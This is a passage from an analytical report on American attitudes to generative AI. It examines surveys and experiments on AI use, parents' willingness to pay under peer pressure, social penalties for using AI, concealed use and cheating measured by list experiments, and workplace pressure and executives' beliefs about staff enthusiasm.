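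|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% |

Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. The 2024 question would count someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up. The 2026 question is slightly stricter, so the change in wording probably didn't cause the rise in reported use.

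Other pollsters also found growth, though they disagree about the level of use. Daily personal use of AI grew from 15% to 21% between April and November 2025, according to NORC (2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026), published a month before that survey, gives a weekly figure of 50%.

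Americans have not warmed to AI as they have used it more. In Pew's surveys, the share who are more concerned than excited has stayed at about half since 2023. Polls by Quinnipiac University (2026) show opinion getting worse over a year in which use grew:

| Share of US adults | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
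| Have used AI to create images | 16% | 24% |
| Volunteered that they had never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% | 55% |
| Expect more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Say the government is doing too little to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

Some of the new pessimists were probably undecided before. The share with no opinion about AI's effect on daily life fell by 7 points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4. Trust didn't grow with use either. In both years, about one adult in five trusted AI's information at least most of the time.

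Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so the people who started using AI may not be the ones who grew more pessimistic about it. Even so, the two groups must overlap. In March 2026, 31% of adults either said they had never used AI tools or gave no answer. Even if all of them thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, at least 43% of adults had used AI and held the same view. Likewise, at least 24% had used AI and expected it to do more harm than good in their own daily lives.

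### What parents would pay

People sometimes use a tool they would rather restrict because everyone else is using it. A father may think ChatGPT is bad for his daughter's education and still let her use it, because he doesn't want her to be the only one in class without it. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, economists Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) tested how strong this pressure is. They recruited parents of 13- to 18-year-olds through Prolific in spring 2025. Their two main experiments included 1,992 parents. The first had 993 participants, all American.

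The researchers offered parents a chance to win a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. Each parent stated the most they would pay for it. One parent in every 100 would win either the subscription or a randomly drawn amount of cash. Winners would get the subscription if their stated value was higher than the cash amount, and the cash otherwise.

Under this rule, parents do best by telling the truth. Suppose the subscription is worth $25 to a mother. If she says $40 and the draw is $30, she gets a subscription she values at $25 when she could have had $30. If she says $10 and the draw is $15, she gets $15 instead of a subscription she values at $25. If she says $25, she always gets whichever prize she prefers.

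Parents gave an answer for each of four scenarios, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers said they would apply the answer for the scenario closest to the true share, so parents had a reason to take all four seriously.

On average, parents would pay $1.83 more for each 10-percentage-point rise in other teenagers' use. As that use rose from 20% to 80%, the amount rose from roughly $17 to $28.

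The first experiment also tested whether a warning would discourage parents. All the parents read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they use it. About half, chosen at random, also read about the Turkish experiment in which students who had practised maths with a chatbot did worse on a later exam taken without it.

The warning changed what parents believed. The researchers asked them to guess how AI had affected students' critical thinking in another study, and paid a bonus for guesses close to the correct answer. On average, parents who had read the warning expected a loss, while the others expected a gain. Yet the warned parents would pay only 36 cents less for the subscription, a difference that chance could easily explain.

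The warning had a much clearer effect on what parents wanted for everyone. The share who said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools was 44% without the warning and 57% with it. Altogether, 458 of the 993 parents, or 46%, preferred such a ban even though their own teenager used AI.

### How two parents can choose what neither wants

Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each make the choice that is best for themselves and end up with a result they both dislike.

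Ana and Tom compete for marks at school. A child who uses AI loses some long-term learning, which the parents count as a loss of 3 points. If only one child uses it, that child gets ahead, which the parents count as a gain of 4 points, and the other falls behind, which they count as a loss of 6. If both use it, neither gets ahead.

| | Tom doesn't use AI | Tom uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana doesn't use AI** | Ana's parents 0, Tom's parents 0 | Ana's parents −6, Tom's parents +1 |
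| **Ana uses AI** | Ana's parents +1, Tom's parents −6 | Ana's parents −3, Tom's parents −3 |

Ana's parents do better by letting her use AI, both when Tom doesn't use it (+1 instead of 0) and when he does (−3 instead of −6). Tom's parents face the same choice, so both children use AI and both families end up at −3. A ban would bring them back to 0.

AI is also worth more to Ana's parents when Tom uses it. It improves their result by 3 points if he uses it and by only 1 point if he doesn't, because falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. This matches the rise in what the real parents would pay.

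Now suppose both families learn that the loss of learning is 3.5 points instead of 3. Each family is still better off letting their child use AI, whatever the other family does, but a ban would now save each family 3.5 points. Information can therefore increase support for a ban without changing anyone's decision about using AI.

It should still reduce what parents would pay, since AI is now worth half a point less to them. To explain why the amount hardly moved, the researchers assume in their formal model that a child's skills are worth more when other people are skilled too. If AI erodes everyone's skills, each child's own loss then matters less to parents, which can cancel out the expected drop in what they would pay. The experiments didn't test that assumption.

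Worse news could also change the decision. With a loss of 5 points, Ana's parents would let her use AI only if Tom used it. With a loss of 7, they would refuse whether or not Tom used it.

### Whether parents took popularity as a sign of quality

People often choose a busy restaurant over an empty one because they assume the food is better. Parents might likewise have offered more for AI because its popularity convinced them it was good, in which case rising demand would reflect growing approval. If so, parents who hear that many teenagers use AI should rate it more highly and be less inclined to ban it.

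Two further experiments tested this. In one, 200 parents imagined that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI, and support for a ban was almost the same in both groups. In the other, the researchers drew on their earlier surveys to tell 674 American parents that either about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. Parents who saw the higher figure rated the quality of Claude Pro, the subscription from the main experiments, only 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, and their support for a ban was 3 points lower. Chance could explain both differences.

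The second of these experiments also tested whether parents had come to see AI as a more important skill for their child's future. Parents who saw the higher figure did not rate AI literacy as significantly more important.

These results make a large effect of popularity on perceived quality unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. Seeing 80% instead of 40% raised parents' own estimates of teenage use by only 15 points. At the rate in the first experiment, a 15-point rise would add less than $3 to what they would pay, and a slightly better opinion of the product might account for that increase. The researchers didn't ask these parents what they would pay, so they couldn't check.

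### Limits of the parent experiments

The warning did not reduce demand in the first experiment, in which every parent also read about a benefit of AI. The second experiment, with 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada, left out the benefit, and the warning reduced what parents would pay by $4.22, or nearly a fifth. It also weakened the effect of other teenagers' use, from $2.09 to $1.41 for each 10 points. The researchers suggest that parents think less about falling behind when nobody has mentioned the short-term benefits. The effect of other teenagers' use appeared in both experiments, so it is better supported than the effect of the warning.

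The evidence for that effect has its own weakness. More than 70% of teenagers already used AI in every region in the data except South Dakota, so the 80% scenario decided the prize almost everywhere, and parents' answers for 20% and 40% had almost no chance of affecting it. The parents didn't know this, and they considered all four scenarios fairly likely. But each parent gave an amount for all four, and seeing them together may have encouraged parents to write bigger numbers for bigger shares. A cleaner test would give each parent just one scenario.

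The sample was also unusual. Only half of the parents passed a question about how the prize worked, and the researchers excluded the rest. In the first experiment, 94.5% of the parents used AI tools themselves, far more than in the general population. The 46% who wanted a ban while their teenager used AI is therefore not an estimate for all American parents. Parents also gave up nothing by supporting a ban, whereas they could lose money by stating an inaccurate price.

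The researchers asked the 458 parents who preferred a ban why they let their teenager use AI anyway. The most common reason was social pressure, but only 20% gave it. Some 13% said their teenager used AI only outside schoolwork, another 13% said they limited or supervised its use, and 11% said they couldn't control it. Nearly a quarter stated an opinion without giving a reason.

The researchers consider the 20% a minimum because short written answers can leave out real motives. But they defined social pressure broadly. For example, they counted a parent who said that a teenager should know how to use AI because it is so common. That answer could reflect a wish to prepare the child for work as much as a fear of the child falling behind classmates.

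### Useful now, worrying later

Most uses of chatbots have little to do with competition. In Pew's February survey, 42% of adults used them to search for information, 25% for fun and 20% for medical advice. Competition matters more at work, as it does at school, and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks.

A simpler explanation is that people find AI personally useful but worry about what it does to society. An angler can support a limit on catches and still go fishing, because one person staying home would do almost nothing for the fish. Some polling fits this explanation. In March, Quinnipiac University found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

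However, the headline figures may overstate how many people think AI is good for them but bad for society. In the ABC News poll, the share of Americans who called AI good for them personally was only 8 points higher than the share who called it good for society. People who hold the first view therefore outnumber those who think the opposite by 8 points. Presumably few people think the opposite, so little more than a tenth of adults may hold the first view. Most people who call AI bad for society probably call it bad for themselves too. The explanation also doesn't fit the 24% or more who had used AI and expected it to harm their own daily lives.

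People who use AI tools they would rather restrict may find them useful for the task at hand but worry about where AI will lead. In Pew's survey, far more adults said chatbots helped their productivity than hurt it, yet more expected AI to affect them negatively than positively over the next 20 years. Similarly, Rainie and Anderson found that most users of large language models reacted positively to their own use, for example because the tools had helped them learn new things. But 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on the tools for answers.

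In the first experiment, 78% of parents agreed that AI tools would help their child now but that they worried about the long-term impact. These mixed feelings can exist without any rivalry between families, but they don't explain why parents would pay more when other teenagers used AI.

The prices give a rough idea of how much each explanation contributes. Parents would pay about $17 if only 20% of teenagers used AI, and about $28 if 80% did. Usefulness probably accounts for most of the $17, which is about three-fifths of the higher price, and social pressure for much of the other $11. Outside school and work, the share due to pressure is probably smaller.

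### What use says about approval

Most AI users do not seem to be reluctant, since people who use AI more also tend to view it more favourably. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 62% of workers in households earning more than $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% in households earning less than $50,000. Among all adults in those households, 52% and 26% respectively expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Income may affect both answers, but the pattern would be surprising if most users were reluctant.

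Voluntary use shows that people find a tool useful, but at least 43% of American adults have used AI and still want more regulation. Growth in use is even harder to interpret, because some people may start using AI because others have. In the example with Ana and Tom, every child uses AI even though every parent would prefer a ban, and usage figures would be the same if all the parents loved AI.

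A pollster could distinguish these cases by asking users how much money they would want to give up AI on their own, and how much if everyone else gave it up too. If the second amount were much lower, many people would be using AI mainly to keep up with others. Bursztyn and other colleagues had already made this comparison with university students who used TikTok. On average, the students wanted to be paid to leave the app on their own, but would have paid to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave it.

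## Why users conceal their use

People who like generative AI have a reason to keep quiet about it, because praising a tool usually means admitting to using it, and others may think less of them for that. For example, if an employee recommends ChatGPT by telling her colleagues that it wrote half her report, they may conclude that she did only half the work. If many users keep quiet for this reason, supporters of AI will seem less common than they are.

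### What an admission costs

Jessica Reif, a doctoral student at Duke University, had heard employees at several organisations say that they hesitated to use generative AI because of what others would think. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 participants, that tested whether such people are right to worry. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and methods. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each experiment.

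In the first study, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or a conventional dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

The second experiment tested whether observers really think this way. The researchers gave 1,215 people short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a coworker, or no help. Participants rated employees with AI help as lazier and less independent, competent and diligent than both other groups, so the penalty was not only for needing help. It appeared regardless of the employees' age, gender and occupation, which the researchers varied across 384 descriptions.

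Employees who used AI were rated worse, but not drastically so. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, a poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll on the first three experiments, plots the effects on ratings of laziness, competence and diligence in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The scale runs from −1 to 1, so the average differences were all smaller than one standard deviation. Even if the difference were a full standard deviation, a randomly chosen AI user would get a better rating than a randomly chosen non-user about a quarter of the time.

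In the third experiment, 801 people completed a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others played hiring managers and chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user. In an office full of AI enthusiasts, people who avoid AI might therefore be the ones who have to hide it. The managers may also have just preferred people like themselves, without thinking that the other candidate was lazy.

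In the fourth experiment, which was designed to find the reason, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used conventional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to consider the AI users lazy, and therefore a worse fit, especially for manual work. For the digital task, which clearly suited AI, AI users were rated a slightly better fit.

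Engineers also penalise one another for using AI, although *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, gives coding as an example of work in which AI users risk less. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to review a piece of Python code, supposedly by another engineer. Everyone saw the same code, but some read that the author had used AI and others that the author had not. Those who read that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average.

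This isn't necessarily prejudice, because good code that someone wrote alone is better evidence of skill than the same code written with help. But that doesn't explain why the engineers penalised women and older workers more heavily for using the same tool to write the same code. Reif and colleagues found no such difference in their experiments, perhaps because they covered many occupations and did not recruit engineers as judges.

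In all these experiments, participants judged strangers. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for a colleague with a long reputation for hard work. The penalty could also go beyond a poor first impression. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that employees are less willing to help a coworker they see as dependent on AI.

Outside work, the penalty depends on what the AI did. People judge its use more harshly for social tasks than for writing code or organising schedules, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, says that using AI for social tasks suggests that the person cares less, not just that they made too little effort. A man may therefore tell his friends that ChatGPT planned his holiday but not that it wrote his best man's speech.

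Many people who use AI probably share the low opinion of its users. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports a nationally representative survey in which most young adults said that using AI makes people lazier and less capable. Its experiments suggest that this view is too sweeping, because practising with an AI writing tool could improve people's writing even though it reduced their effort.

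### The 60% and the 90%

Someone who hides AI use from colleagues may also hide it from a pollster. *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) looks for this among students, using an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI, but 90% believed that the average student on campus did. Imas says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that the largest group reported using AI no more than one day a week, while the median estimate for other students' use was four to five days.

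The researchers used indirect questioning, which relies on people being more candid about others than about themselves. A student who won't admit to using ChatGPT may say that her friends use it. On this reading, social desirability bias makes the 60% too low, and the 90% is closer to the truth.

But the students could also be honest about themselves and wrong about everyone else. They hear others discuss ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, but they don't notice when someone writes an essay without it. The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate how much their peers drink. When students report drinking less than they think their peers do, researchers usually conclude that they misjudge their peers. Ling and colleagues conclude from a similar gap in AI use that students misreport their own behaviour.

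Part of the gap may come from the question itself. If exactly 60% of students used AI and every student knew this, they could all correctly say that the average student uses AI, because the typical student would be a user. The survey would then show 60% for own use and 100% for the average student, even though nobody had lied or misjudged anything. The University of Chicago treats both figures as estimates of the same number, but that would be right only if students had estimated what share of their peers use AI. The gap in days per week is harder to explain this way.

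The researchers then showed the two figures to 98 undergraduates in a separate online survey and asked why they differed. Students mostly attributed the difference to shame. They said admitting to AI use was like admitting that you are "lazy" or "not able to complete coursework independently". One thought students feared expulsion. Another disagreed, writing that only a small portion of students rely on AI for coursework and lead others to assume that most do.

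These answers are good evidence that students know what they risk by admitting AI use. They are much weaker evidence of how many of the 338 concealed their use, because the 98 could only guess. A student who already believed that nearly everyone uses AI would conclude that the 60% was false. The follow-up also can't show how much of the 30-point gap comes from concealment and how much from overestimation. If the true figure were 75%, for example, each could account for half.

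Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%, partly because of seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops in class. This is direct evidence that many students use it, but seeing the same screens could lead students to overestimate how many do. Imas acknowledges that only records of what people do on their computers could establish the true figure.

Self-reported use varies widely between campuses. *Undergraduate usage of generative AI in spring 2026* (2026) covers a survey by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher in which 84% of students at one American university said they used generative AI at least weekly. At St. Olaf College, only 13% said they used it often or very often. Shame might explain some of the difference, but so might the students' subjects, the colleges' rules and the wording of the questions. Concealment can't have been widespread at the first university, since at most 16%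 of respondents could have been hiding weekly use.

Students may also hide their AI use from teachers but not from researchers. *The AI Use Gap*, by Oré Gálvez, Choque Pomasunco and colleagues, found a gap between the AI use that students in the Peruvian Andes reported and the use they declared. An anonymous survey may therefore capture much of the use that students don't mention in class.

### Counting people who won't confess

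A list experiment lets researchers estimate how many people have done something embarrassing without learning who has. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 200 office workers into two equal groups. The first group sees three harmless statements: "I own a bicycle", "I have been to Italy" and "I ate breakfast today". The second group sees the same three plus "I have passed off AI's work as my own". Everyone reports how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.

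If each group has 100 members, and the first averages 1.5 true statements while the second averages 1.8, the totals are 150 and 180. Because the researcher formed the groups at random, the harmless statements should account for about 150 in both. The other 30 must come from the fourth statement, so about 30% of the second group have passed off AI's work as their own. A worker who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two statements are true.

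*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. One group saw four harmless statements, such as having received a top mark or planning to take a summer course. A second group saw the same four plus one about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT, and a third saw the four plus one about intending to. The researchers then asked the first group directly whether they had cheated with ChatGPT and whether they intended to.

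| Statement | Average count without it | Average count with it | Share according to the list | Share who said yes directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had cheated with ChatGPT | 1.821 | 2.058 | 23.7% | 9.6% |
| Intended to cheat with ChatGPT | 1.820 | 2.036 | 21.6% | 22.5% |

More than half of the students who had cheated apparently denied it when asked directly. But students admitted planning to cheat as often as the list estimate predicted. One plausible reason is that the university can punish students for cheating but not for planning to. Students who cheat fail the course the first time and face expulsion if they do it again. If so, these students concealed their cheating mainly because they feared punishment, not because they were ashamed.

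The method protects people's privacy but makes its estimates less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. The estimate of 23.7% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 37%. Estimates for small groups are even less precise. Nguyen and Goto's figures imply that about −10% of women in their first two years had cheated. A true share can't be negative, but an estimate can be, by chance, when it is calculated by subtracting one average from another.

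Later studies have also measured cheating indirectly. Newton, of Swansea University, used a modified list experiment to estimate that 22% of the British students surveyed had cheated in the academic year 2023/24. Igor Chirikov and colleagues published a much larger study in *Science* in May 2026, using data from spring 2024 on more than 95,000 students at 20 American universities. According to Kapoor, writing for the University of California, they found that about two-thirds of students used generative AI and that at least 9% of those users had cheated with it. The share who had cheated was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov calls the numbers conservative, partly because they only count students who recognised that what they did was against the rules.

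These studies measured cheating, which many students would hide whatever tool they used. They don't show how many people conceal ordinary use, such as asking ChatGPT to explain a theorem. Ling and colleagues could have measured that by adding "I use AI" to a list, but they would have needed a larger sample. If counts varied as much as they did in Vietnam, 338 students would give a margin of error of more than 20 points, too wide to distinguish 75% from 60% or 90%.

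### How shame works on campus

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone's using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it*, interviewed 23 students at a large American public university between May and July 2025. One student often noticed people in class turning their screens down to minimum brightness when they switched to ChatGPT. The student joked that a very dim screen probably meant someone was pasting in a quiz, and took the dimming as a sign of shame.

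Others described choosing whom to tell. One student told only close friends about using AI, for fear of getting a reputation as "not as good of a worker". Another, who used it daily, felt "extremely guilty". Friends also influenced how students used AI. Members of a hockey team used it very carefully or not at all, because anyone caught misusing it would embarrass the team. Students whose friends used it openly often did the same, even when a teacher had forbidden it.

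Shame can affect people who haven't used AI. One participant's friend had put bullet points in her part of a group project, and her teammates wrongly accused her of using AI. The teammates, who were using AI themselves, wanted her to rewrite the whole document so that it wouldn't look as if they had. The same participant had run classmates' discussion posts through an AI detector, which flagged 80% to 90% of them. Detectors can mistake human writing for AI's, so a student who trusts one could easily overestimate how many classmates use AI.

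Confusing rules give students another reason to conceal their AI use. One class might allow AI for research while another bans it. A student who had misread a syllabus withdrew from the course after hearing that the instructor was reporting AI users for academic review. In such cases it is hard to tell whether students stay silent out of shame or caution.

The dimmed screens also show that concealment often fails. Students in these interviews thought that almost everyone used AI, but they knew much less about how their classmates felt about using it, because finding out would have required a conversation.

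Fu and colleagues interviewed only people who had used AI and volunteered to talk about it, so the study can't show how common shame is. People may also hold back in front of a researcher. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of shame and guilt among 19 computing students, used fellow students as interviewers because the researchers expected participants to be less open with faculty or graduate students.

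### Whether the stigma is fading

In August 2025 Imas predicted that "AI shaming" would last only a short or medium time. Calculators are a precedent, since students stopped feeling ashamed of them after schools decided where they belonged. The Duke experiments partly support this prediction, since frequent users were less inclined to see other users as lazy. If using AI makes people more tolerant, the penalty should shrink as use spreads.

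But the causation might run the other way, with tolerant people taking up AI first. Those who start later, because their employer or classmates leave them little choice, could keep their low opinion of it. American attitudes to AI in general have not improved as use has grown.

*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* also counts against a simple link between familiarity with AI and tolerance of its use. Its 1,030 participants assessed made-up advertisements for family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book appointments with the AI users. The effects were stronger among younger participants, although young adults use chatbots the most. Some of the difference may come from participants favoring doctors who promise never to use AI, rather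 than penalizing those who do. Patients may also want more caution from a doctor than from a classmate.

Students were still inclined to hide their use in 2026. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) asked students how far they agreed with statements such as "I intend to conceal my use of AI tools in coursework". Agreement averaged 3.67, presumably out of 5, compared with 3.05 for statements that the people around them supported their use of AI.

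Some users also appear to be open about their use. In Henricksen and Gallagher's survey, 84% were willing to tell a researcher that they used AI weekly. Some of Fu's interviewees expected less stigma at work, where, as one put it, companies were "shoving it down everyone's throats".

The stigma persisted into 2026, but these studies can't show whether it has weakened, because their participants and questions differed. Repeating the second Duke experiment every year, with the same descriptions of employees, would show whether the penalty is shrinking.

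### Hidden users and hidden supporters

Even if every student in Chicago who denied using AI was secretly using it, that wouldn't show that they all supported it. Some people hide their use because they expect others to disapprove, and some because they disapprove of it themselves. *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI* (Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, 2025) interprets students' secrecy in terms of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Someone who saw nothing wrong with using AI would feel less of that discomfort.

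The experiments on the social penalty also tested reactions to people who use AI, not to people who praise it. A retired teacher who says that AI will be good for medicine reveals nothing about her own work, and her friends may think no less of her. A researcher could look for hidden supporters by including a statement such as "I am glad that generative AI exists" in a list experiment and comparing the result with answers to a direct question. Secret users might not agree with the statement. One student Fu and colleagues interviewed felt "ethically, morally, and just personally uncomfortable" using AI, but found it too useful to give up.

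## What employees and executives say and assume about AI

When a chief executive praises AI at every staff meeting, employees who doubt it may have the most reason to keep quiet. A programmer who calls the new coding assistant overrated could look resistant to change just as managers are deciding whom to lay off. So critics of AI have their own version of the claim about hidden supporters, which is that many employees have doubts and their bosses mistake silence for enthusiasm.

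### Dash's majority

Dash writes that most engineers, product managers and others in technical jobs find large language models useful. But Dash says they also think the industry has absurdly overhyped the models, forces them on everyone and ignores valid criticism, which makes it hard to concentrate on the uses where the models might help. They would like people to treat AI as a "normal technology", open to the same scepticism as any other.

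According to Dash, tech workers don't say what they think of AI because they fear for their careers. Tech companies have laid off hundreds of thousands of technical staff, often in repeated rounds that frighten those who remain, and workers worry that anything short of cheerleading would be "a career-limiting move". Outsiders therefore hear mostly from billionaires and people trying to build a following on LinkedIn.

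Dash's evidence is that "virtually 100% of tech experts I talk to" feel this way. But an engineer who loves AI may not bring it up with a well-known critic of the industry's leaders. Doubters who speak freely to Dash probably also speak freely to colleagues they trust, so the people they mislead are mainly managers and the public.

### What developers report

A 2025 survey of 49,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, partly supports Dash. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 84% used or planned to use AI in their work, up from 76% a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share with a favourable view fell from 70% to 60%, and the share who distrusted AI's accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

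Developers' use of AI and their distrust of it are both rising, which fits the description "useful but overhyped". But these figures don't show how many developers think AI is overhyped or feel that employers are forcing it on them, and someone who views AI favourably could believe both. The sample also isn't random. Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead may visit less, so the survey could overrepresent sceptics.

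Smaller studies confirm that some developers feel the pressure Dash describes. A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) reported that management expects new features "way faster because 'we have AI now'". *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions about the burden of AI-assisted work, quotes one who described "a huge push" for teams to adopt tools like Cursor, an AI coding program. Complaints are to be expected in such discussions, so the study can't show how common the pressure is. These developers were also complaining online, so people who keep quiet at work may be vocal elsewhere.

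### Workers who pretend

The staffing company Howdy.com asked more than 1,000 full-time US professionals about pressure to use AI. According to HR Dive, 75% said their employer expected them to use it, one in five felt pressured to use it in situations they were unsure about, and one in six sometimes pretended to use it. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey by the human resources association SHRM, 45% of entry-level and early-career workers reported pressure to use AI.

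Macao News reports that 92% of Howdy.com's respondents agreed with their leaders' approach to AI. If that figure and the 16% who pretended to use AI both cover everyone in the survey, at least half of the pretenders agreed with the approach, so their pretending may not reflect the hidden doubt that critics have in mind. Some may have had no time to learn the tool. The 92% is also evidence against extending Dash's argument to professionals in general, although people can agree with their company's approach and still think the industry oversells AI.

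Workers also change what they say about AI depending on their audience. In a 2025 survey by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, 28.4% of Generation Z workers exaggerated their AI use to some people and 13.5% downplayed it to others, according to Fortune (2025). Pretence may be declining, as Fortune (2026) reports that the share of workers who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3% in a year. But pretending to know about AI is different from pretending to be enthusiastic about it, since an enthusiast who has missed the latest news might also pretend to know about it.

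Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School describe a closer match, which they call symbolic adoption, where employees appear to support a new tool and then avoid it. In HRD's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, Narayandas describes the attitude as "I will smile, but I will not adopt." He and Zhang argue that AI threatens people's sense of their own competence. A recruiter whose software draws up the shortlist and recommends whom to advance keeps the job title but may wonder what expertise is left. Salespeople resisted early sales software for a related reason, refusing to enter data that might expose how they really won deals. This explains why someone might feign support but doesn't show how many people do. Dash's engineers differ from these employees because they use AI and keep their criticism to themselves.

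### Fear of speaking up

In a survey by WRITER, which sells AI agents to businesses, three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* takes this as a sign that leaders underestimate anxiety among their staff.

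The two results can both be true. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, as many as seven in ten feel safe, so an executive who says that employees are comfortable could be right about most of them, but would be wrong to overlook the other three. An employee might also report a dangerous error without hesitation but never risk telling a manager that AI is overhyped.

Employees have grounds for caution. *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (WRITER, 2026) reports that 60% of companies plan to lay off staff who won't adopt AI. WRITER sells AI and benefits when such news makes workers hurry to adopt it, and the planned layoffs may not happen, but an employee who reads the headline may not want to take that risk. The survey can't test Dash's claim about technical workers, because its employee sample was 1,200 non-technical staff who already used AI.

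None of these surveys measures concealed doubt directly. That would require asking employees what they think of AI and whether they have told their manager. A list experiment among engineers, with "AI is overhyped" as the sensitive statement, would also measure doubt among those who don't trust an anonymous survey.

### Do executives overestimate enthusiasm?

The best-known figures on what executives believe come from an August 2025 survey of about 1,400 US employees. Lovich, Meier and Taylor (2025) report in *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong* that 76% of executives believe employees are enthusiastic about AI, while only 31% of individual contributors (employees who manage no one) share this view. Deborah Lovich works for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on adopting AI and so has an interest in finding a problem that leaders need help with. Stephan Meier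 is a professor at Columbia Business School.

The 31% is easy to misread as the share of employees who are enthusiastic themselves. Lovich, Meier and Taylor invite that misreading on the website of BCG's research institute, where they write that 31% "expressed enthusiasm" and that leaders are "more than two times off the mark". The American Society of Employers' *The AI Enthusiasm Gap* repeats it, contrasting the 76% with the 31% of employees who "say they actually are" excited.

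Columbia Business School's survey slides, *Employee Centricity in an AI World*, show that people of every rank rated the same statement: "Employees feel enthusiastic and optimistic about AI adoption in our organization." The 31% and the executives' 76% therefore both measure second-order beliefs, in this case beliefs about how employees in general feel. In a separate question, people chose three emotions that described their own feelings.

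| Answer | Individual contributors | Middle managers | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that employees feel enthusiastic and optimistic about AI adoption | 31% | 51% | 76% |
| Agree that employees feel well informed about the organisation's AI strategy and tools | 29% | 58% | 80% |
| Mainly positive emotions of their own | 63% | 86% | 96% |

The label on the last row is an inference. Columbia Business School reports that 33% of frontline employees and 4% of executives listed more negative than positive emotions, so the 63% and 96% are probably the shares who listed more positive than negative ones.

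If so, the share of individual contributors who had mainly positive feelings was twice the share who thought employees were enthusiastic. They may be underestimating one another's enthusiasm, which is the opposite of what critics of AI would expect. But the list also included hope and openness, which people can feel without being enthusiastic.

The 76% figure also doesn't show how far off executives are, because nobody asked them what share of their staff was enthusiastic. If 60 of a company's 100 employees like AI, an executive who agrees with the statement is right about the majority, and a clerk who disagrees may be thinking of the other 40. The respondents also came from many industries and company sizes, and the survey apparently didn't match executives with their own staff. An executive at a software company and a clerk at a hospital could both be right about where they work.

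The survey is better evidence that executives cannot reliably judge how their staff feel about AI from how they feel themselves. Almost no executives had mainly negative feelings about AI at work, but a third of frontline employees did.

An independent survey also suggests that employees are more positive than the misread 31% implies. University of Georgia's *Using AI at work* reports that Henley Business School, part of a British university, surveyed 2,900 full-time workers and found that 58% were optimistic about AI at work. But 61% felt overwhelmed by the pace of change, and 63% sometimes chose not to use AI tools available to them.

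### Executives and middle managers

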